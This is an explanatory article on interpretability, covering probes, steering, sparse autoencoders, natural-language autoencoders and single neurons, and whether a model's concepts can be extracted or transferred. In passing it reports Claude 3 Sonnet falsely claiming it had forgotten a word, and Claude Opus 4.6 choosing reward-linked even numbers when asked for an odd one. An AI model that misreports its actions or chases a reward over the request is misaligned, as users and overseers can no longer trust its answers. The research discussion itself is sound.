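# Whether learned concepts in a trained AI can be copied or extracted individually

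## What copying or extracting a concept would mean

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training, rather than on rules written by a programmer. A language model, for example, learns by predicting the next word across a great deal of text. After training, it can answer questions about elephants and distinguish them from rhinos, although nobody gave it a part labelled "elephant". Researchers want to know whether they can read the concept of an elephant, switch it on, delete it or move it to another network without changing anything else the network has learned.

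"Concept" here means something a system can detect and use across many inputs, such as "elephant" or "true statement". This definition depends only on what the system does, and leaves open whether a network understands elephants in some richer sense.

### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. When a transformer processes the sentence "The elephant crossed the road," it cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, it keeps a running vector called the residual stream, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing an input, so they change from sentence to sentence. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, which are the fixed numbers that determine how the network computes its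 activations.

Somewhere in the middle layers, the activation vector at the word "elephant" differs from what it would be if the sentence were about a lorry. A researcher can collect activations for many sentences with elephants and many without, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a vector, called a direction, that the researcher takes to stand for the concept. A direction used to detect a concept is called a probe. To apply it, the researcher multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the probe and adds up the products. A high total counts as "elephant present".

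The same vector can also be added to the activations to change what the model does, which is called steering. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, replace the activations h with h + αrv, where v is the direction scaled to length one, r is the median length of the activation vectors at that layer, and α sets the strength. They use α = 1, so the added vector is as long as a typical activation vector, and they apply it at every position from 16 onwards in prompts of 128 tokens. They work out that, to a first approximation, steering toward one word changes the score of any other word in proportion to the dot product of their two directions. If "mammoth" points partly the same way as "elephant", steering toward "elephant" also makes "mammoth" more likely.

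Overlap of this kind may be unavoidable. A vector of 4,000 numbers has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model seems to handle far more concepts than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons (the individual units in a layer) by letting the concepts overlap. For instance, three concepts can share a flat plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Adding one unit of "elephant" then lowers the reading for each of the other two by half a unit. This interference does little harm when the concepts seldom appear together. In thousands of dimensions, a great many directions also fit at nearly right angles, so each overlap can be small. The overlap still makes it harder to isolate a single concept. Researchers built sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions,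 largely to separate overlapping concepts.

### Five operations under one name

People use "copy" and "extract" for at least five different things:

1. Reading a concept, which means telling from the activations whether it is present.
2. Changing behaviour through it, for example by steering.
3. Removing it, so that the network can no longer use it but still does everything else.
4. Carrying it to a system that already has it. The sender's direction, after some translation, does the job of the receiver's own.
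5. Installing it in a system that lacks it.

Success at one of these does not imply success at another. A probe can detect a concept that the network computes but does not use. If the next layer multiplies the relevant number by zero, the probe reads the concept perfectly, but steering with it has no effect. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) makes this distinction for whole internal models of the world, defining "learned" and "causal" separately.

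Steering along a direction can also work when a probe along that direction detects nothing. Suppose sentences about elephants move a pair of activations along (1, 0), and the next layer adds the two numbers together. A push along (0, 1) raises the output exactly as much as an equal push along (1, 0), but a probe along (0, 1) can't detect elephant sentences because they never move the activations that way.

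It is harder to show that a concept has been removed than to show that it can be read or steered. The network may also store the concept somewhere the probe didn't find, in which case reading and steering work but deletion fails. Even a successful deletion may remove related concepts, such as mammoths along with elephants.

Carrying a concept's direction from one model to another is easily mistaken for installing the concept. If a translated elephant direction makes the receiving model talk about elephants, the receiver already had the machinery that turns such a vector into sentences about trunks and tusks. The translated vector only activates that machinery. Installing a concept means building the machinery, which a training run can do without anyone having located a direction in either model.

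### Why copying the numbers fails

Copying the numbers that give a concept's direction from one model into another does not transfer the concept, even when the two networks behave identically.

Suppose a layer produces activations h, and the next layer starts by multiplying them by a weight matrix W. For any invertible matrix M, we can change the earlier weights so that the layer produces Mh, and replace W with WM⁻¹. The next layer then computes WM⁻¹Mh, which equals Wh, so the network gives the same output for every input even though its weights and activations have changed. Murphy and Brostow state that changing the basis at one layer of a transformer and absorbing the inverse into the later layers leaves its function unchanged. If training scores only the outputs, all these versions score the same, so there is no particular reason for two runs from different random starting weights to end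 up with the same coordinates.

This freedom has limits. Inside its layers, a network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's number separately. Reordering the neurons just before this step is harmless, but mixing their numbers with a general M changes the result. The residual stream has no such step of its own, so the argument applies most strongly to directions in it.

A two-dimensional example shows the damage. Model A represents "elephant" along (1, 0) and "the text is in French" along (0, 1). Model B is identical except that its activations are rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x), and its next layer reverses the rotation. Both models read the same French sentence about an elephant, and someone adds A's steering vector (2, 0), unchanged, to the activations of each.

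| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| French direction | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Activations for the sentence | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Elephant and French readings | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Activations after adding (2, 0) | (5, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Readings afterwards | 5 and 1 | 3 and −1 |

The push works as intended in A, but in B it leaves the elephant reading unchanged and reverses the sign of the French reading. If the vector is first rotated by 90 degrees, to (0, 2), B's activations become (−1, 5), which gives an elephant reading of 5 and a French reading of 1, the same as in A.

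Copying a direction from one model to another therefore requires translating it with M, which is unknown for real models. Researchers estimate it by giving both models the same words or sentences and fitting a map from one set of vectors to the other. In the toy case, M is a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles. If M instead doubled the first coordinate and left the second alone, a vector added to the activations would have to double along that first axis, while a probe that reads them would have to halve along it to give the same reading. Murphy and Brostow say that only the pairing of a reading vector with an added vector is intrinsic to the network. Angles between concepts are preserved only if M is a rotation or reflection, up to overall scale. Under the doubling, two directions 45 degrees apart can end up about 27 degrees apart. How well these angles carry over therefore depends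 on whether independently trained models differ by something close to a rotation or by a more complicated map.

### The philosophers' version

Philosophers reached this problem first, in a dispute about meaning. Paul Churchland had proposed that a neural network's activations form a space in which nearby points have similar meanings, a view called state-space semantics. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that meanings can be compared this way only within a single space. Comparing your concept with mine requires already knowing that our spaces have the same dimensions, and deciding whether two dimensions mean the same thing raises the original problem of sameness of meaning again.

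Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think*, answered that comparing two networks does not require matching their dimensions. They proposed that points in two networks represent the same things if the distances between the points are the same in both. Their procedure shows m inputs to both networks, computes the distance between every pair of activation vectors within each network, and correlates the two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances. Models A and B above would match perfectly by this measure. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly rescaling one of the spaces does not change the correlation, and the networks can have different numbers of neurons.

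Laakso and Cottrell tried it on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a set of light readings across the visible spectrum, which they encoded in four ways, as if for four species with different eyes. They trained five networks with three hidden units on each encoding. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks that shared an encoding, and above 0.8 across the three encodings that came directly from the light readings.

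Some of that agreement existed before training, because two of those three encodings correlated with each other at nearly 1 and the third correlated with both at about 0.6. The fourth encoding is the better test because it simply numbered the samples from 001 to 627, and its distances were almost uncorrelated with those in the other encodings. Networks trained on it still correlated with the rest, though somewhat less. But Laakso and Cottrell point out that the samples were sorted by colour, so a sample's number contained a good deal of information about its category.

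The distance test can also score two networks as dissimilar when they compute the same function. As the algebra in the previous section implies, stretching a network's activations along one axis and undoing the stretch in the next layer changes the distances but not the network's output on any input.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, were unconvinced for another reason. They replied that the axes of a neural space are neurons, while the axes of a semantic space are properties such as hard or heavy, so a match between neural spaces shows nothing about meaning without a further argument, which Churchland had not given. Suppose my concept of a rock consists of positions on three scales: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. You place rocks at the same points on those scales, but you also have a scale for how alive things are, and you think rocks are livelier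 than turtles. My space fits inside yours, but we still don't share a concept of rock. They made a similar point about brains. If a group of neurons in which a certain pattern causes flight were put into a larger brain with the group's internal wiring intact, the pattern might not cause flight there, or might have no effect at all.

If a concept is whatever a system can detect and use, the rock example is somewhat less persuasive, because nobody is claiming to have matched meanings in Fodor and Lepore's sense, but the flight example is as persuasive as before. Matching geometry is a reason to expect that a transferred direction will work, but the only way to find out is to test it in the receiving system. Fodor and Lepore's complaint about similarity also still applies, because similar things are similar in some respect, and which respect can matter. An imitation diamond is designed to resemble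 a diamond, but few people would pay the same for it. A transferred direction that reproduces most of an effect may likewise lack the part somebody needed.

Neuroscientists had the same difficulty testing computer models against brain recordings, because no one knows which unit of a model corresponds to which cell or which spot in a scan. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) describes this problem. The method of the same name compares the pattern of similarities among stimuli in the model with the pattern in the brain, instead of matching units.

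### Trading concepts between machines

Also in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether AI systems could share what they learn. Their larger dispute was whether a single AI project might get far ahead of the rest of the world. Sharing mattered because a project that can buy knowledge from others has less reason to get ahead of them all by itself. Yudkowsky thought there would be little such trade. If two AIs each see an apple for the first time and form their own concepts of it, "their thoughts are effectively written in a different language." He thought it would be easier for a new system to relearn everything from some standard examples. In *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson answered that visionaries always build incompatible things, that commercial software developers work harder at common standards, and that loners who start from scratch rarely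 beat groups who can pool improvements.

Yudkowsky argued from the diversity of AI designs. The change-of-basis argument suggests that the barrier to copying concepts exists even between two systems of the same design, but that in the best case a single matrix can translate between them. Hanson's reply relied on builders agreeing on standards. Later experiments explored whether someone could translate between systems already built without a shared standard.

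The idea of finding the same concept in two different models came up explicitly in a 2020 online discussion about how people might control GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. Users steered it with written prompts, and some participants expected that researchers would soon do better by manipulating the hidden layers directly. One participant objected that the next model would have different hidden layers, so researchers would have to start over, whereas a prompt had a fair chance of working on both models. The proposed long-run solution was to find a concept in one model, work out which pattern in the world it tracks, and look for whatever tracks the same pattern in the other model. If the pattern is real, a better model should have some structure for it, because its predictions would suffer otherwise.

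Another participant suggested, as a shortcut, having the first model generate examples of the concept, feeding them to the second, and seeing which neurons activate. Someone objected that this works if the concept sits cleanly in one neuron, but a sufficiently powerful network might have no compact part for "elephant" and might get its predictions from something closer to simulated physics. One could train a third model to mark out the concept in the second network, however complicated its boundary, but someone would have to define what counts as correct. The best answer offered, which its proponent conceded was hacky, was to copy the first model's feature as it behaves on that model's data, then look for cases where the two models' notions of the concept differ and have people judge them.

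The same discussion included a further worry, that a model may not learn the intended concept in the first place. A network that predicts labels on photographs may do best by modelling the process that leads people to write "koala", which usually but not always agrees with the presence of a koala. Copying the network's "koala" concept would then copy a proxy for the animal's presence.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that models trained on more data and more tasks move toward a common representation of the reality behind the data. *An Ontology of Representations*, an essay on LessWrong, rejects this along with John Wentworth's related natural abstraction hypothesis. It argues that today's systems are converging on the statistics of a human-scale world, filtered through human instruments and theories. This objection matters more for whether a network's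 concepts are the right ones than for whether they can be moved between models, because a direction can still be transferred between two models that share a human bias.

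## Extracting concepts from activations with sparse autoencoders

The elephant direction in the previous section came from comparing sentences with and without elephants, so a researcher had to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on a model's activations, doesn't need a list of concepts. It learns a large dictionary of directions, and researchers work out afterwards what each one represents.

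### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each dictionary entry, or latent, has two vectors. The encoder vector reads from the activations, and the decoder vector adds to the reconstruction. An activation vector h goes through two steps:

1. The encoder takes the dot product of h with each latent's encoder vector, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. The result, fᵢ, is the activation of latent i.
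2. The decoder multiplies each latent's decoder vector dᵢ by fᵢ and adds up the products, plus a constant vector b. This gives the reconstruction ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the vectors and constants to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The term in brackets is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more latents than h has numbers could rebuild h in infinitely many ways, most of them using many latents at once. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the vectors to match, without making the activations any sparser. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, has no sparsity penalty and instead keeps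 only the k largest activations on each input.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this loss to train three dictionaries on activations from the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized language model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to about a third that the latents did not capture.

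Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't label its latents, so researchers look at the texts on which each latent activates most strongly and guess what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly 1,000 activations against the proposed label, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. This checks that the concept is present when the latent is active. It is harder to check that the latent is active whenever the concept is present, and they had no rigorous way to do so at scale.

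### The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet

Latent 31,164,353 of the largest dictionary activated most strongly on passages that mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues tested it on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and no other latent had a higher average activation in any of them. The latent also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the dictionary only on text.

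They then held the latent at ten times the highest value it had reached on real text, whatever the prompt was about, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. In May 2024 Anthropic put a version of the model with this latent turned up on the web for 24 hours. *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's announcement of the demonstration, reports that the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day when asked for a love story. Anthropic pointed out that it had neither told the model to play a bridge nor retrained it, and called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the activations.

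The word "surgical" describes the intervention better than the result, since the model now brought up the bridge in reply to most questions. But the experiment confirmed the latent's label in a way that reading more examples could not. Templeton and colleagues had chosen the label from texts about the bridge, and the latent had the predicted effect in conversations about other topics.

Two other latents give better evidence that the model uses a concept, because their effects go beyond a change of topic. One activates on the names of functions that add numbers. When Templeton and colleagues held its activation high while the model read a short program that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and said that the function returns a sum. The other activates on many kinds of error in several programming languages. When they held its activation high, the model produced an error message for correct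 code. When they held it at a large negative value, the model responded to code containing a bug with the output that the corrected program would have produced.

Reading and steering therefore worked, but neither requires the latent to be a self-contained unit. The bridge latent activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether this came from the model itself, overlap between directions, a flaw in the dictionary or a slightly wrong label.

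The dictionary also lacked latents for some concepts the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept gets its own latent depends largely on how often it occurs in the training text. They estimated that capturing a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with around a billion working latents. Enlarging the dictionary is also inefficient, since about 65% of the latents in the largest one never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. The researchers thought that finding every concept in every layer with current methods would take far more computing power than training the model had.

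A reconstruction can include a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. This raises the question of whether an existing latent, such as the one for the bridge, is a basic part of the model or one of several ways to describe the same activations.

### Whether latents are individual units

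A larger dictionary can have several latents where a smaller one has a single latent. The smallest of the three Claude dictionaries had one San Francisco latent, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting ("feature" is a common name for a latent or for whatever it represents).

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) examines whether some dictionary size is the right one. It calls a set of units canonical if the set is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Its test of completeness, SAE stitching, adds latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, the latent supplies information the smaller dictionary lacked, and the paper calls it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that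 information and the combined dictionary counts it twice. Such a latent, which the paper calls a reconstruction latent, can replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

The researchers trained eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Trying every combination of latents would have taken too long, so they classified latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A latent in the larger of two dictionaries counted as novel if its decoder vector had a similarity below 0.7 with every decoder vector in the smaller one.

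By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. One of them activates on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest latents in the smallest dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the smallest dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the error of the dictionary containing the latent rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smallest dictionary had left something out altogether rather than describing it more coarsely. Error was still falling between the two largest dictionaries, so there is no sign that even the largest was complete.

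Stitching also showed that some latents in the larger dictionary each resemble several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one, which the sparsity penalty favours. A researcher who finds the "blue square" latent might conclude that the network has a separate blue-square concept, even though it represents blue and square independently.

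Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder vectors of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 entries, called meta-latents, and used about four of them on average to rebuild each of 49,152 decoder vectors. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary small dictionary. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's vector with the nearest one from such a dictionary, the reconstruction became only slightly worse.

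I find the decomposition less complete than the Einstein example suggests.

The meta-latents account for only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and the rest may well include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German physicists. Leask and colleagues also checked the decompositions by giving GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the descriptions of a latent's parts and asking which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But the four wrong options were latents picked at random, so a rough description would often have been enough.

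If even part of the Einstein vector represents "scientist" in the model, then extracting "Einstein" by subtracting the whole vector from the activations also removes some of "scientist".

### Why the sparsity penalty hides concepts

Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary with one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lowercase l. Anyone who wants the concept "starts with L" can use both. The paper also describes a more troublesome pattern called feature absorption.

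The experiments mainly used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind had published for it. The task was to name the first letter of a word. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S. It activated on most of them but not on "short", where a latent for that specific word activated instead. The "short" latent's decoder vector pointed slightly in the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of that direction.

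When Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero, the model's preference for S over other letters fell sharply. They then removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent's vector and repeated the test, and the effect largely disappeared. The latent was carrying the information that "short" starts with S, even though its label doesn't mention the letter.

The loss function explains why training produces this. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles. The word "short" always starts with S, so c never appears without p. Two dictionaries can then reconstruct every input perfectly:

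| | Separate latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A adds | p | p |
| Latent B adds | c | p + c |
| Activations on "snake" | A = 1, B = 0 | A = 1, B = 0 |
| Activations on "short" | A = 1, B = 1 | A = 0, B = 1 |
| Sparsity penalty on "short" | 2λ | √2 λ, about 1.41λ |

The absorbing dictionary has the lower loss, so training moves toward it. An encoder can easily implement the exception. If latent A's encoder vector is p − c, its value is 1 on "snake", whose activation is p, and 0 on "short", whose activation is p + c.

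Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data with four known directions. When the four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared in that pair but did not affect the other two. They also found absorption in every one of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

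This is a serious problem for extracting a single concept. Deleting the "starts with S" latent would leave the model able to spell "short". A latent labelled "deception" might likewise fail to activate on a particular kind of deception. Labelling latents the usual way would not reveal this gap, because it uses only texts where the latent is active.

### Training the dictionary again

If latents correspond to real parts of a model, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find most of them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each matched it to the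 same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

Only 30% of latents were shared for a dictionary of about 131,000 trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B. For a dictionary of about 33,000 trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42% were shared. Even across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. For example, one activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well.

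The proportion of latents that reappear across runs depends a lot on the method. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with the older penalty-based SAEs than with TopK ones, and less agreement as dictionaries grew. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of about 16,000 latents on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. They compared only decoder vectors, which is an easier test. About half of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. Penalty-based dictionaries did much better, with 81% of latents stable, but they explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. More training helped at first, but about 8% of the latents were still unstable after 10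 billion tokens.

The unstable latents contribute less to the model's next-word predictions than their number suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable latents from the reconstruction, then removed four times as many unstable ones because those activate less often. Removing the stable latents still worsened the predictions far more. Many of the unstable latents respond to word fragments or punctuation.

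The individual directions of the unstable latents differ between runs, but together they occupy much the same region of activation space, so they are not simply noise. Two mapmakers can likewise describe the same land using different pairs of perpendicular axes. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 80 directions spread through a 32-dimensional space and 20 more confined to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but a latent from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They note that this may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

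They also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Very few latents were stable, but automatically written labels could still score well. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a latent corresponds to something the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which a statistical oversight produced apparent activity in a dead fish. It argues that, for many of the questions researchers ask, more than one explanation fits the record of a network's computations.

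### A concept that needs a plane

Some concepts may not have a single direction to recover. Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for representations that do not break down into independent directions. They found that the days of the week lie around a circle, as do the months of the year. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

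Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one. A probe pointing at Monday then gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. Its output distinguishes Monday from the other days, but not Tuesday from Sunday. Steering is similarly limited, because no single vector added to the activations moves every day two days ahead. Moving two days ahead means turning by about 103 degrees, and the straight arrow from Monday to Wednesday points in a different direction from the arrow from Thursday to Saturday.

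To extract the concept of the days of the week, a researcher needs two directions that span the plane of the circle, the circle's centre, and each day's position on it. Steering then means moving a point around the circle. A sparse autoencoder provides this information only indirectly, through a group of latents that trace the circle together, and someone has to recognise that they belong together. Extracting a single latent would capture only part of the concept.

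The exact shape of the days-of-the-week representation is in dispute. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) revisits it in Llama 3.1 8B with 6,720 prompts that express uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." A ring has no obvious place for "either Monday or Thursday" because the arc between them already represents Tuesday and Wednesday.

### Useful without being unique

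A dictionary can be useful even if another would work equally well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

Templeton and colleagues give a good example of this usefulness. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, although a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its input. Just before the reply, a latent for internal conflict was active, and they say they might not have thought to look for it. Holding this latent at twice its maximum activation made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. They also built directions by subtraction from the same handful of examples they had used to find latents,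 but most of those directions failed to steer the model as intended.

When there are plenty of labelled examples, an ordinary probe can do better than a sparse autoencoder. In the first-letter task, no latent that Chanin and colleagues tested matched a probe trained for that task. Sparse autoencoders therefore seem most valuable for discovering concepts nobody has thought to test for, and a probe is probably the better tool once the concept is known.

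It may also be possible to reduce seed dependence. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained a new dictionary starting from those. It was more stable than a standard dictionary and explained nearly as much variance.

None of this makes a latent a separable part of the model. Some researchers look for separable parts in the weights or in single neurons, which would need no dictionary. A dictionary is tied to the activations it was trained on, so using it on a different model requires a map between the two models' activations.

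### Describing an activation in words

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which describes a method that reconstructs activations from ordinary text instead of a dictionary. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few paragraphs about it. Another, the reconstructor, consists of the model's earlier layers and turns that text back into an activation vector. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that lets the reconstructor recover the original activation, and teaches the reconstructor to recover it more accurately.

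Both networks start as copies of the model that have been trained on summaries. At first the reconstructions account for 30% to 40% of the variance, and further training raises this to between 60% and 80%. The training goal doesn't require the text to make sense to a human reader, so the two networks could in principle have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

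The descriptions can express combinations and relations that a fixed list of latents can't, but they contain many false statements. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records might name a source the passage never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur across neighbouring words are more often true. The descriptions generally agree with SAE latents but tend to be more specific.

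This method represents a concept as a phrase in a text description of an activation, and editing the phrase produces a direction. Claude Opus 4.6, given the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", was planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of the activation at the end of that line and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both descriptions back into activations, subtracted one from the other, and added the scaled difference to the model's activations. When the scaling was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

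The rabbit edit changed several related ideas together, but another experiment came closer to changing only one. Its prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, then asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a single token and steered the model with the average difference. Odd answers became much more common than when they steered with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. Because they computed the direction from that one token, the experiment doesn't show whether it would reverse the meaning of "reward" in other prompts.

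## Whether single neurons already hold single concepts

A sparse autoencoder's latents vary with the random seed, but a network's neurons are fixed parts of the network. If each neuron already stood for one concept, researchers would not need a separate dictionary of concepts. They largely gave up on this idea because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped gather that evidence, announced that he had misread it. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons have a function a person can understand, so researchers can study them directly. Cammarata previously worked on interpretability at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

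### What a neuron adds

Most of a transformer's neurons sit in blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), one in each layer. In many recent models a neuron has three fixed vectors, g, u and w. It reads the residual stream h with the first two,

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h),

and adds a × w to the stream. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero, so g · h works as a gate. When the gate is open, the sign of u · h determines whether the neuron pushes the stream along w or along −w. Researchers call these two signs the neuron's poles, and each can have its own job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", because it adds a fixed direction whenever the context opens the gate.

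SiLU acts on each neuron separately, so neurons don't have the change-of-basis problem that affects the residual stream. This makes individual neurons distinct units of the computation, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them has a meaning.

### Cats, cars and dogs

The best-known evidence that single neurons can represent several concepts comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts that researchers found a neuron in it that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called neurons with several meanings polysemantic, and the leading explanation for them was superposition.

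*Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Chris Olah, Cammarata and others, added an apparent case of superposition in InceptionV1. The signal from a car detector appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons in the next layer. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, so that later neurons could recover it from that combination.

Cammarata now explains both cases differently. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), he re-examined the cat-and-car neuron's connections with other neurons and the images that activate it, and concluded that it detects a sharp V shape that opens outward. Fox faces, some flames and some jets of water also activate it, while rounded shapes suppress it. Any two things have something in common, so a shared description is easy to find after the fact. This one is more convincing than most because it also covers flames and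 water jets, which are unrelated to cats or cars, and explains what suppresses the neuron.

Researchers used to find out what a neuron detects by generating an image that activates it as strongly as possible. 高 (2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that InceptionV1's training set has far more pictures of dogs than of cars, and that this procedure tended to get stuck on images of dogs. Cammarata's team studied the dog neurons by tracing signals through the circuit and switching parts of it off. They concluded that the neurons detect a symmetrical object facing the camera. A car seen from the front also activates them, and the signal then continues to the neurons that classify cars as well as those that classify dogs.

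More importantly, if the network had stored "car" among the dog neurons, a later part of the network would have to read that combination back out, and Cammarata reports that nothing does. He also writes that this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another.

Even so, a neuron with several meanings doesn't prove superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways a neuron can come to have several meanings. In one of them, the concepts lie at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons, so each neuron responds partly to several concepts even though there is enough space for all of them. Similarly, explaining the two famous examples without superposition doesn't rule it out elsewhere, and DeepTech深科技 notes that the hypothesis also has theoretical and experimental support.

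### Retraining the image model

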